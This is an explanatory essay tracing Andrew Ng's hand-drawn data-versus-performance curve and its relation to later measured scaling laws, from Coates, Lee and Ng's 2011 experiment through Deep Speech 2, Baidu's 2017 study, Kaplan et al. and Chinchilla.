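# Andrew Ng's data-versus-performance curve as an early statement of scaling

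## What the curve claims

Andrew Ng's data-versus-performance curve is a chart about machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It shows the amount of data on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. The line for older algorithms climbs and then goes flat, while the line for large neural networks keeps climbing. Ng is a Stanford computer scientist who helped set up the Google Brain project in 2011 and became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2014. He used the chart in talks, an online course and a book to explain why neural networks, an idea several decades old, had suddenly begun to work so well. The chart is interesting today mostly because it resembles what researchers now call scaling, the steady improvement of AI systems as their builders add data, computing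 power and model size.

### The terms

The chart concerns supervised learning, which Ng (2018) defines in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineering teams, as learning a function from x to y using labelled examples (x, y). For a spam filter, x is an email and y records whether a person marked it as spam. In an interview with Fortune (2015), Ng called this X-to-Y mapping a very narrow form of learning. The program learns from a training set of labelled examples, and engineers check it on examples outside that set, because a program could score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. A learning curve plots accuracy or error on these unseen examples against the number of training examples. Some people also use the phrase for a plot against training time.

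Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters. In *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, a 2017 talk at Stanford's business school, Ng gave one of the simplest examples, predicting the price of a house from its size by fitting a straight line. The line has two parameters, its slope and its starting height. A neural network connects many small units of this sort, with the outputs of some becoming the inputs of others, and a large network can have billions of parameters.

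Capacity is how complicated a pattern a model can represent, and a neural network's number of parameters is a rough measure of it. The straight line has very little capacity. Suppose that prices rise steeply among small flats and level off among mansions. A straight line can't fit that pattern, however many sales records there are. The early records determine its slope and height, and later ones barely change them. More data then brings almost no improvement, and that stretch of the learning curve is called a plateau.

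### Two versions of the drawing

The simpler version has two lines and appears on a slide titled "Why deep learning" in Ng's deck for ExtractConf, an October 2015 data conference. The line for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, keeps rising, while the line for older learning algorithms levels off.

The fuller version has four lines. Ng built it up during a September 2016 talk, *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*, using a spam filter as the example. The horizontal axis shows the amount of spam data collected, and the vertical axis shows the filter's accuracy. The lowest line represents older algorithms, and the lines above it represent a small, a medium-sized and a large neural network. The same graph appears in the business school talk, in a lecture for Ng's course on Coursera, the online-teaching company Ng co-founded, and in chapter 4 of the book, "Scale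 drives machine learning progress".

With two lines, the curve contrasts an old kind of method with a new one, but with four it mostly contrasts models of different sizes. At the business school, Ng said that performance keeps going up only for a very large network, which implies that smaller networks also plateau, though later and at a higher level than logistic regression. On that reading, any model too small for its data will plateau, whether the method is old or new. This version of the claim is more interesting, and it is easier to test because an experimenter can hold the type of model fixed and vary only its size.

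### The argument, premise by premise

Ng starts from the fact that people spend more of their time on laptops and phones, where their activity leaves records that a learning algorithm can use. In the 2016 talk, Ng said society had moved to the right along the horizontal axis over ten or twenty years. Some tasks leave no such records, but for many the growth in data is hard to dispute. An internet company that shows an advertisement, for example, learns at once whether the user clicked, so it collects labelled examples at almost no cost.

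The flat line represents older algorithms. Ng's standard examples are logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the input and turns the total into a probability, and the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. Ng writes in the book that their performance "usually" plateaus and says "often" in the 2016 talk, so the claim doesn't cover every case. Ng offers little explanation for the plateau beyond remarking, more than once, that the older methods seemed unable to make use of so many examples. The house-price line suggests one possible reason, but it applies only while the features stay fixed, because adding features also gives the older method more capacity.

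The third premise behind the rising line is that larger neural networks keep improving for longer as data accumulates. In 2016 Ng said that a large network has the "capacity to absorb" the data. This is the premise for which Ng came closest to describing a measurement. In *An Advocate of Deep Learning*, a *strategy+business* interview from the same year, Ng said that by building huge networks "we can measure the performance" of the algorithms, and that it "just keeps going up" with more data, but the interview gives no figures.

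The fourth premise, that hardware had improved, is needed to explain the timing, because neural networks were old and the internet was not new either. Ng credited Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip, and especially GPUs, graphics processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. With these, researchers could finally train networks large enough to make use of the data they already had.

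Ng concluded that the best performance needs both a very large network and a great deal of data. With a fixed number of parameters, adding training examples stops improving performance at some level that depends on that number. Adding parameters brings no dependable gain while the training set is small. Ng therefore told the 2016 audience that an AI group should sit next to a group of supercomputing specialists, since hardly anyone can master both fields.

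### Ng's own qualifications

A small network does not always beat a traditional algorithm. When people who saw the four-line drawing asked about this, Ng said that at the left end of the chart, where data is scarce, the order of the lines is "not that well defined" and depends on who puts more work into engineering the features, meaning the measurements a person chooses to extract from the raw input. A motivated engineer with an SVM might well win there. Kevin Zakka, who watched the livestream, also noted in *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning* (2016) that the trend is more prevalent with big data, where larger networks replace hand engineering.

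Ng puts the qualification in a footnote in the book, which is perhaps why people so often omit it when they copy the diagram. He concedes that the diagram also shows neural networks ahead on small datasets, but that this effect is less consistent than their lead on huge ones. With 20 training examples, the choice between logistic regression and a neural network might not matter much, and the hand-made features will matter more. With 1 million examples, Ng would favour the network. These two numbers are the closest the horizontal axis comes to having a scale, and the lines might separate anywhere in the almost five orders of magnitude between them.

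In the 2016 talk, Ng also gave an example from the left end of the curve, where data is scarce. Doctors sometimes estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. A network that went straight from image to age would need far more X-rays with known ages than anyone had. Ng recommended using deep learning to find the bones, measuring their lengths, and working out the age from those with a simple method, so that human knowledge about bones would make up for the missing examples.

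Performance also depends on factors other than size and data. The book says that "many other details such as neural network architecture are also important", architecture being the way the units connect, and the Coursera lecture credits new algorithms. One of its examples is the switch from the sigmoid to the simpler ReLU as the function each unit computes, which made training much faster and so made larger networks practical. The lecture adds that scaling works only up to a point, because eventually the data runs out or the network takes too long to train.

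Ng also drew a ceiling, but in a different graph, with time instead of data on the horizontal axis. It shows rapid progress up to human-level performance and often slower progress beyond it. One possible reason Zakka lists from the 2016 talk is that noise in a dataset may set a theoretical limit. If an email is ambiguous, or the person who labelled it made a mistake, no model can be right every time. The error that remains is called irreducible error. Accuracy therefore has to level off at some point, even for the largest network.

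Ng's later remarks narrowed the first premise. Asked about China's advantage in data, Ng told Fortune (2021), "Don't buy into that hype", and pointed to opportunities in many sectors that do not need massive datasets. At a conference held by the data-labelling company Scale AI, Ng argued for a shift from big data to good data, especially outside the consumer internet. On this view, the curve still describes data-rich tasks, but most industries do not have that much data.

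### What the drawing leaves out

The drawing has no units on its axes, no named dataset and no formula, and its rising line stops at the edge of the picture. *Where does the "deep learning needs big data" rule come from*, a question on a site for data scientists, reproduces a figure that it attributes to a "famous slide from Andrew Ng" and asks whether anyone knows what the figure is based on.

Without units on the axes, a reader cannot tell whether the curve shows an algorithm that has stopped improving or one that is improving at a constant rate. Consider a hypothetical algorithm whose error halves with every tenfold increase in data: 20% at 1,000 examples, 10% at 10,000, 5% at 100,000 and 2.5% at 1 million. On ordinary axes, its accuracy rises to 95% within the first tenth of the width and gains only 2.5 points over the rest, which most people would call a plateau. On logarithmic axes,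 where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten, the same four error rates fall on a straight line with no sign of slowing.

Ng's curve is so bare that people can read several claims into it. Its lines spread apart towards the right, so the choice of algorithm matters most where data is plentiful. This fits badly with a common reading, that more data beats better algorithms. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* makes a similar argument to that reading, observing for example that Google's 2014 image classifier used a variant of a 25-year-old algorithm but a collection of labelled images only four years old.

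Ng claims that bigger models do better if they have enough data, not that they always do better. In a footnote, he declines to rank them firmly when there is little data. In the book's opening chapter, he lists both a bigger and a smaller network among the ideas that a struggling team might try.

The claim that improvement is predictable goes furthest beyond the sketch. The book calls a bigger network and more data "one of the more reliable ways" to improve performance. That gives the direction of the change, but an engineer couldn't use it to work out how many points of accuracy another million examples would add. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that if researchers know how performance changes with the number of data points, they can plan their resources and estimate how good next year's models will be. They need a fitted formula to do this, such as the power laws that other researchers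 later measured, and Ng's curve doesn't have one.

### When Ng drew it

The earliest dated copies of Ng's curve come from 2015. The curve is usually dated to the early 2010s, but that date fits his argument for scale better than it fits the drawing.

The case for scale had already been made by then. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, a post on Google's blog, wrote that machine learning could be far more accurate and that their team was working on large-scale approaches. Ng (2013), in the slide deck *Deep Learning*, names "scaling up" as the technical challenge and includes a chart from Ng's Stanford group of accuracy against the number of features. It also reproduces a 2001 plot by Michele Banko and Eric Brill of accuracy against training set size, with the motto that the winner is not whoever has the best algorithm but "who has the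 most data." The deck contains neither the four-line drawing nor the two-line one. The Banko and Brill plot even runs counter to those drawings, since it shows older algorithms improving with more data.

The curve's horizontal axis counts labelled examples, but in those years Ng emphasised learning without labels. The 2013 deck lists learning from unlabelled data as one of the two big ideas of deep learning. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), written three months after Baidu hired Ng, describes software that learns without labels as a central goal of the new laboratory. The Harvard Crimson (2014) reported a talk that September in which Ng called methods dependent on labelled data impractical, and the report mentions no chart. This evidence is circumstantial, and a student newspaper could easily have left out a slide. Ng also often drew the curve by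 hand, so an earlier showing may have left no copy.

The abstract of Ng's March 2015 keynote at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia put the claim in words, stating that deep learning systems "scale well by absorbing huge amounts of data" (insideHPC, 2015). The ExtractConf slide followed in October. After the 2016 talk, Ng taught similar material at NIPS, a leading research conference, as *Nuts and Bolts of Building Applications using Deep Learning* (2016). By 2017 he was introducing the drawing to business students as the "one picture that I always draw". The Coursera lecture was available by 1 December 2017, the date on a student's notes on it, *Why is Deep Learning taking off* (2017). A Stanford deep learning class still assigns the course containing the lecture in its autumn 2026 syllabus.

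## The experiments behind the curve and the investment it supported

Ng has credited a different chart with persuading him to bet on scale. In a late 2024 letter, *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, he wrote that if he had to pick a single reason for starting Google Brain and making scale its first goal, it would be a diagram made by Adam Coates and Honglak Lee of his Stanford group. He remembered presenting it in 2010 at a meeting of CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. The diagram plots accuracy against the number of features a model learns from images, rather than against the amount of data.

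People easily confuse the two charts. In *Andrew Ng*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Ng told the same story of accuracy rising as Coates made the model bigger. The host summarized this as "bigger datasets will result in better performance", and Ng did not correct him.

Ng also recalls in the letter that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, advised him to invent algorithms instead of betting on scaling. In *Andrew Ng*, a 2022 interview with Strickland for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Ng describes a similar warning from a "very senior person", whom he does not name, that starting Google Brain would be bad for his career. Ng gave both accounts a decade or more after the events, and both make him look right, so they are better evidence of what he believed than of how opinion in the field was divided.

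### The Stanford experiment

In 2010 most researchers who wanted programs to learn features from unlabelled images were working on cleverer algorithms and deeper networks. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) kept to a single layer and varied simpler things, above all the number of features. A feature here is a pattern the program finds for itself, such as an edge at a certain angle.

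Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The program worked in stages:

1. It cut random patches, 6 pixels by 6, out of the training images and evened out their brightness and contrast. In some runs it also "whitened" them, which removes the correlations between pixels.
2. A learning algorithm found a set number of features, K, in these patches without seeing any labels.
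3. The program measured how strongly each feature appeared at every position in an image. A picture 32 pixels square has 27 × 27 = 729 such positions.
4. It added up the responses in each quarter of the picture, which gave 4K numbers per image, and a linear SVM learned the ten classes from those numbers and the labels.

The researchers compared five ways of producing the features. Two used K-means, a decades-old clustering method that finds K typical patches, called centroids. The "hard" variant records only which centroid is closest to a new patch. The "triangle" variant gives centroid k the value max(0, μ − z_k), where z_k is the patch's distance from that centroid and μ is its average distance from all of them, so any centroid further away than average gets a zero. The third method, Gaussian mixtures, gives each patch a probability of belonging to each cluster. The last two were small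 neural networks, the sparse autoencoder and the sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM).

The researchers tested K, the number of features, at 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600. Accuracy generally rose with K for all five methods, although the line for Gaussian mixtures stops at 800 because larger ones were slow and difficult to train. The triangle variant of K-means, with whitening, did best, reaching 77.9% on the test images with 1,600 features, so the researchers raised K to 4,000 and got 79.6%, which beat every published result.

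| Method | Layers of features | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (hard), 1,600 features | 1 | 68.6% |
| Sparse RBM, 1,600 features | 1 | 72.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder, 1,600 features | 1 | 73.4% |
| K-means (triangle), 1,600 features | 1 | 77.9% |
| K-means (triangle), 4,000 features | 1 | 79.6% |
| Earlier work: mean-covariance RBM | 3 | 71.0% |
| Earlier work: convolutional deep belief network | 2 | 78.9% |

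### Size, depth and data

The experiment supports the part of Ng's curve that concerns model size, because the labelled images stayed the same while the model grew. An SVM with 1,600 features has sixteen times as many inputs as one with 100. The gains did get smaller, however. Increasing the features two and a half times, from 1,600 to 4,000, cut the error from 22.1% to 20.4%, a relative reduction of about 8%.

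Coates and colleagues suggest that size may matter more than the choice of algorithm. The CIFAR-10 results only partly support this. At 1,600 features, the best and worst methods in the table are 9.3 points apart, but both are K-means, so the whole gap comes from how the program turns distances into features. On NORB, a set of images of toys, the methods scored within a point of one another, which fits the claim much better. How densely the program sampled each picture also mattered, since moving the patch two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least 3 points.

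The chart that convinced Ng to scale up deep learning looked to others like a reason to doubt it, because one layer had beaten networks of two and three layers on a dataset closely associated with deep learning researchers. *NIPS 2010* (2010), a blog post from that December's conference, called the paper "The Deep Learning Killer" and reported that Lee, standing at the poster, agreed it was a blow to the field. Lee answered that deep learning should move to larger images and more complicated datasets. One reader objected that a good shallow network doesn't rule out a better deep one, and the blogger conceded that the "Killer" title reflected his own reaction and not the authors' intention.

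All the results in the chart used the same amount of labelled data. The paper's closest test of the effect of labelled data is a trial on STL-10, which has only 100 labelled images per class. The researchers shrank the images to CIFAR-10's size, ran the same system with 1,600 features, and got 51.5% accuracy, compared with 77.9% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the drop to the shortage of labels and concluded that the method works best with large labelled training sets. This is consistent with Ng's drawing, but the two datasets differ in their images as well as in the number of labels, so the two results do not form a learning curve.

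The winning system also consisted of K-means and an SVM, the sort of methods whose performance levels off in Ng's drawing. They kept improving because the researchers kept adding features, as one would expect if older algorithms plateau only while their features stay fixed.

### The slides of July 2013

The 2013 slide deck *Deep Learning* is better evidence than Ng's memories because he made it when the bet was still recent. Microsoft's website files the deck under January 2013, but it probably dates from July. The programme of Microsoft Research's *Faculty Summit 2013* (2013) lists slides by Ng for a panel on deep learning in Redmond, Washington, on 16 July, with Bengio and Lee as fellow speakers. The panel chairs' slides, which Microsoft Research (2013) keeps in the same folder, cite an article of 27 June 2013, so the talks can't have taken place in January.

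In the deck, Ng asks twice what matters most. He answers with Banko and Brill's data chart for supervised learning and with the Stanford chart for learning features without labels. He comments on the Stanford chart that the specific algorithm is important, but that algorithms that can scale to many features "also have a big advantage".

The four-line drawing of 2016 looks like a combination of these two charts, with the amount of data along the bottom and a separate line for each model size. This is an inference from the slides. The drawing adds the implication that a large model gains more from extra data than a small one does. Testing that requires training models of several sizes on several amounts of data each. Coates and colleagues varied the model size and kept the data fixed, while Banko and Brill varied the amount of data, so neither chart shows how model size and the amount of data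 interact.

### Larger networks on cheaper hardware

Ng's group began working with GPUs before it had the chart. In the 2024 letter, Ng recalls presenting work at NeurIPS in 2008 on training neural networks with GPUs. Ian Goodfellow, then an undergraduate, built the group's first GPU server in his dorm room. Another senior researcher told Ng that CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, looked like too much work, but Ng told Strickland that he changed this person's mind.

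At Google, Ng could train much larger networks. The one that made Google Brain famous in 2012 had 1.15 billion parameters. According to the 2013 deck, the team trained it for a week on 10 million images from YouTube, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The images had no labels, yet one unit in the network came to respond to faces and another to cats.

The team then tested the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 20,000 categories to choose from, it named the right one 19.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the best earlier system and 0.005% for random guessing. This was the result people quoted, but the lead was much narrower on an older version of the collection with 10,000 categories, at about 20% against 17%. The rival systems relied largely on features that people had designed, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with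 the effect of a different method. The deck also gives these scores for only one size of network, so they don't show how performance changes with size.

The team used unlabelled images because of a separate belief, that most learning happens without labels. Ng said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, had sketched an argument for this on a napkin around 2005. The brain has about 10^14 connections, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds. If each connection stores one bit, a person has to take in 10^5 bits every second, and no parent supplies labels at that rate, so most learning must happen without them. Ng now calls the argument crude, and says that his team was right about scale but wrong about how soon learning without labels would produce useful results. The later drawing reflects that change of mind, since its horizontal axis counts labelled examples.

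Ng also built a GPU system at Stanford, because he could move faster there than inside a large company. MIT Technology Review reported that in 2013 Coates led a Stanford team whose network roughly matched the Google Brain system for $20,000, a 50th of the cost. This implies that Google's version cost about $1 million. The Stanford system is good evidence for Ng's premise about hardware, since it showed that a university laboratory could afford a network of that size, but it provides little evidence about whether such a network is worth having.

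### Baidu and the rocket

Baidu hired Ng in May 2014 to run its research. It planned to spend $300 million over five years on a new laboratory in Silicon Valley and a development office on the same floor. Ng hoped to have 70 researchers and engineers there by the end of 2015. Coates led the laboratory. Training a speech recognition model took a week or more, and Ng wanted to halve that time because a team that waits a week for each result can try only about 50 ideas a year.

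The laboratory's first big project was speech recognition. In December 2014 it released Deep Speech, a recogniser that used one large neural network in place of several separately engineered stages. Speech suited Ng's argument because Baidu had so much speech data. In a talk covered by BigDATAwire's *How Baidu Uses Deep Learning to Drive Success on the Web* (2014), Ren Wu, a scientist at Baidu's existing deep learning institute, said the company was already training on 10,000 hours of speech and well over 100 million images. The company's training sets were growing tenfold every year, and a training run took weeks or months.

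In a Fortune interview, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015), Ng used a rocket analogy to explain the need for both data and large computers. The computers are the engine and the data is the fuel. A rocket with a small engine and plenty of fuel won't leave the ground, and one with a huge engine and little fuel won't reach orbit. Ng added that the supply of data had outpaced computing power for a decade, and that computing power was now catching up and in some cases overtaking it.

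The curve shows how performance changes as data grows, and a reader could take it as advice to collect more data. The rocket analogy shows that the better investment depends on whether data or computing power is in short supply. A company with Baidu's data should buy computers, while one with idle computers should look for data. Ng advised scaling both at the same time, and he called his view that they drove most of the progress "an unpopular opinion in academia".

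### Did the argument move the money?

The link to Google Brain is well documented. TIME reports that in 2010 Ng sent Google's leadership a proposal to train neural networks with vast amounts of data and computing power, and that Google accepted it. Ng says the Stanford chart gave him the conviction to make the pitch with Sebastian Thrun, who started Google's self-driving car project. Ng is the best source on his own motives, and the 2013 slides show that he was using the chart to argue for scale long before the argument became respectable.

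Jeff Dean, who worked on the project with Ng at Google, also had a reason to try it. He had written an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors. According to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a conversation between the two men, Dean now thinks it was "a huge mistake" not to have made the network bigger as he added processors. When Ng made his proposal, Google had the machines and at least one senior engineer who was ready to use them.

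It is harder to say how much of Google's later spending followed from this. Ng told Fortune (2018) that Google Brain was "arguably the single biggest force" in turning Google into a great AI company, but he had led the project and was explaining what his new business could do for its customers. MIT Technology Review likewise credits the 2012 network with leading Google to invest heavily, hire experts and buy start-ups.

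Two other results were pushing companies in the same direction at the time. Microsoft's researchers, working with Hinton, had cut the error rate on a standard speech test from about 23% to under 15% after more than ten years without improvement. Then, in autumn 2012, Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin with a network trained on labelled images. They formed a company and auctioned it that December, with bids rising by a million dollars at a time until Google won. That purchase is hard to credit to Ng's argument. Hinton has since said he did not fully learn the lesson about bigger models until 2014.

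Baidu made much of its investment in deep learning before Ng arrived. Kai Yu opened its deep learning laboratory in Beijing in the summer of 2012, and by November the company was using the technology in voice search, where errors fell by a quarter. That year Baidu also committed $1.6 billion to two data centres in Shanghai, although these had to serve the whole company, not only its neural networks. In April 2014, a month before Ng arrived, chief executive Robin Li told investors that deep learning had helped to raise profits and revenues by choosing advertisements that people were more likely to click. Yu also urged Ng to take the job, and Baidu seems to have hired him because it already believed in deep learning.

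Wu's talk, four months after Ng's appointment, shows how widely people at Baidu shared the reasoning. Wu credited the same two causes as Ng, more data and more computing power, and called computing "the real driving force". He may have picked this up from Ng, but his institute was already training large networks before Ng came. The $300 million laboratory is stronger evidence of Ng's influence, since Baidu gave him its research organisation to run and Coates followed him there from Stanford. But other companies were competing for the same researchers, and Baidu might well have built a Silicon Valley laboratory under someone else.

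The hand-drawn curve probably came too late to affect any of these decisions, since the earliest dated copies are from 2015. Any influence it had on spending came through the managers and engineers who saw it afterwards. TIME quotes Ng's estimate that about 8 million people have taken an AI class from him, so the potential audience was very large, but enrolment figures don't show what their employers bought. The Baidu laboratory contributed more clearly to the argument. Its researchers measured how error fell as they added speech data to Deep Speech 2, the successor to the first system, and in 2017 they published a study of the same relationship across several tasks.

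## How the rising line became a measured scaling law

Ng's rising line turned into a measurement when researchers recorded a model's error at several amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. For a learning curve, the usual formula is

error = αm^β + γ

where m is the number of training examples. The exponent β is negative and determines how fast the error falls as m grows, while α determines how high the curve starts. The last term, γ, is a floor that the error never gets below, either because the model has too little capacity or because the data contain irreducible error. When γ is zero, the formula is a pure power law and gives a straight line on log-log axes. With a larger γ the line bends and levels off. The formula can therefore describe both lines in Ng's drawing, the rising one with a low floor and the flat one with a high floor.

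### Deep Speech 2

Baidu's speech group published an early set of such measurements in December 2015. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), including Ng and Coates, trained a 68-million-parameter network on random samples drawn from about 12,000 hours of labelled English speech. They measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, on recordings kept out of training.

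| Hours of labelled speech | Error on ordinary recordings | Error on noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

The researchers described this as a power law in which ten times the data cuts the error by about 40%. On ordinary recordings, that holds only for the second tenfold step. The error fell by 53% between 120 and 1,200 hours and by 39% between 1,200 and 12,000, whereas a pure power law would give the same percentage both times. The formula with a floor fits much better. Fitting it to the first, second and last figures in that column gives an exponent of about −0.46 and a floor of about 5.6%, and the resulting curve predicts the other two figures to within 0.1 percentage points. A floor is expected because the network stayed the same size throughout.

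In a separate test on the full collection, the team enlarged one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters, and the error fell from 10.6% to 7.8%. The team had now varied both data and model size on the same task, but still not together. They also suspected that the variety of speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much as the number of hours, an effect that a chart of data quantity can't show.

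### The Baidu study of 2017

Two years later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, varied data and model size together. For each task they took a leading published network and drew subsets of its training data, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each subset they looked for the version of the network that did best on a fixed set of unseen examples by changing the number of layers or the number of units per layer. They also switched off regularisation, which limits how much a model memorises its training data, because it reduces the model's effective capacity. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time across many processors.

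The study's main curves therefore join the best results from networks of increasing size, while each of Ng's lines shows results for a single network size. The last column of the table below follows from the exponents if the power law continues and the floor is zero.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | True class not among the five best guesses | −0.488 | 4 times |
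| Image classification | Best guess wrong | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Characters wrong | −0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation | Words or word pieces wrong | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy loss | −0.066 | 39,000 times |

The two rows for images come from the same networks, so the steepness depends partly on the scoring method. The type of network made little difference to the steepness. Two quite different speech recognisers had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296, and a better design mostly lowered the whole curve by a constant percentage. However, the study tested only neural networks, so it doesn't show whether older algorithms have a flatter curve.

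Hestness and colleagues divided a typical learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has so little data that it does no better than guessing, as the image networks did with fewer than about 25 pictures per class. In the second, error falls as a power law as the data grows. In the third, only irreducible error remains. They reached the third region on toy problems but never on a real task.

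Their speech experiments come closest to Ng's four-line drawing because they also held the network's size fixed. A network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. One with 87 million stayed close to the best achievable curve up to much larger amounts of audio. These match Ng's small, medium-sized and large networks, but with measured amounts of data on the horizontal axis. The 6-million-parameter network had three and a half times as many parameters as the smallest one and could use five times as much audio. In the other tasks, too, the best model size grew more slowly than the data. For next-word prediction, ten times the data required about five times the parameters.

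### What the exponents mean

At an exponent of −0.30, ten times the data cuts the error almost exactly in half, since it multiplies the error by 10^−0.30. Baidu's speech recognisers therefore improved at the same rate as the hypothetical algorithm whose accuracy went from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. On Ng's axes, their steady power law would look like his flattening line.

Loss falls far more slowly with data in language modeling. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With the unrounded exponent of −0.0656, ten times the data lowers this loss by only 14%, and halving it takes 2^(1/0.0656), or about 39,000, times the data. The largest subset in that experiment was 40% of a billion-word collection, so halving the loss from there would take about 15 trillion words. Even that estimate is optimistic, because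 no model can predict every next word with certainty, so the loss levels off above zero.

### Model size, raw text and a budget

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made the phrase "scaling laws" famous. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

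This is still Ng's x-to-y mapping in form, with the preceding text as x and the next token as y. But y comes from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything. Ng had told Fortune in 2015 that computers had only "incredibly rudimentary" algorithms for learning without labels. He was right about the direction of the curve, but unlabeled data, which he had largely set aside by then, extended it furthest.

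Kaplan and colleagues found separate power laws for the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the amount of training compute, meaning the total number of calculations. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, provided the model had enough text. They also combined size and data in one equation:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

L is the loss, N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the exponents are α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.095. The equation describes the neural-network lines in Ng's four-line drawing. When text is scarce, the second term dominates and networks of all sizes do about equally well. As the amount of text grows, the lines separate and the loss for each size approaches its own lower limit. With unlimited text, the fitted constants give a loss of about 3.4 for 10 million parameters, 2.8 for 100 million and 2.4 for a billion. Ng was right about the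 pattern, including the need to enlarge the network and the dataset together.

Ng's drawing puts the line for a large network above the line for a small one, but it doesn't show the extra computation the large network needs. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND calculations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For 100 times the compute, their rule gives a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times the data.

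Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that rule. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with its own constants, and with both exponents positive because the powers are now in the denominators. For a model of fixed size, the first two terms together are the floor γ of the learning-curve formula. E is the irreducible part, and A/N^α is the part due to limited capacity.

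Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute should go into a model ten times larger trained on ten times the data. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning-rate schedule, the plan for making smaller adjustments to the model as training proceeds. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for all its models, so the losses it measured partway through a run were higher than a shorter run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

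DeepMind's researchers tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Their earlier model, Gopher, was trained with the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than 7 points above Gopher. Ng had told companies to scale both data and computers, but they could not have used his drawing or his rocket analogy to choose between these two models.

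### Did Ng's team get there first?

In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng calls a result by "my team at Baidu" a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. His description, a straight line on a log-log scale, best fits the 2017 study, but Ng is not one of its nine authors. He announced his resignation on 22 March 2017 and planned to leave the following month, according to Reuters' *Baidu Chief Scientist Andrew Ng Resigns from China Search Giant* (2017). Y Combinator (2017) interviewed Coates as director of the Silicon Valley laboratory that August, and the study appeared in December. Some of the work may have begun while Ng was there, and two of the nine, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, had worked with him on Deep Speech 2. Ng can fairly take credit for building the group, but not for the study itself.

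Deep Speech 2 gives Ng a better personal claim. It lists him as an author, describes its results as a power law, and appeared two months after the earliest dated copy of his drawing. But it covers only one task and a hundredfold range of data, and its results depart from a strict power law. The broader 2017 study deserves to be called a precursor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) credits it, followed by Kaplan and colleagues, with laying the foundation of the field.

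Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined Ng's group at Baidu in late 2014 and guided the 2020 work at OpenAI. In a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he recalled adding layers to the speech network, training it for longer and giving it new data, and seeing "very consistent patterns". He said it helped that his assignment was simply to build the best speech recogniser possible, with plenty of data and GPUs, whereas an academic would have needed a clever new idea. He did not mention a drawing. At first he assumed that the pattern was specific to speech.

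In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, recorded in late 2024, Amodei said that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". The remark understates the measurements in Deep Speech 2, which he co-wrote, but it suggests that he took mostly an expectation from Baidu rather than a measured result. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and a group at OpenAI were "among the first to recognize" scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. Ng and Amodei both have an interest in the story, and their accounts are compatible if Ng's laboratory supplied the early evidence and OpenAI supplied the general law for language.

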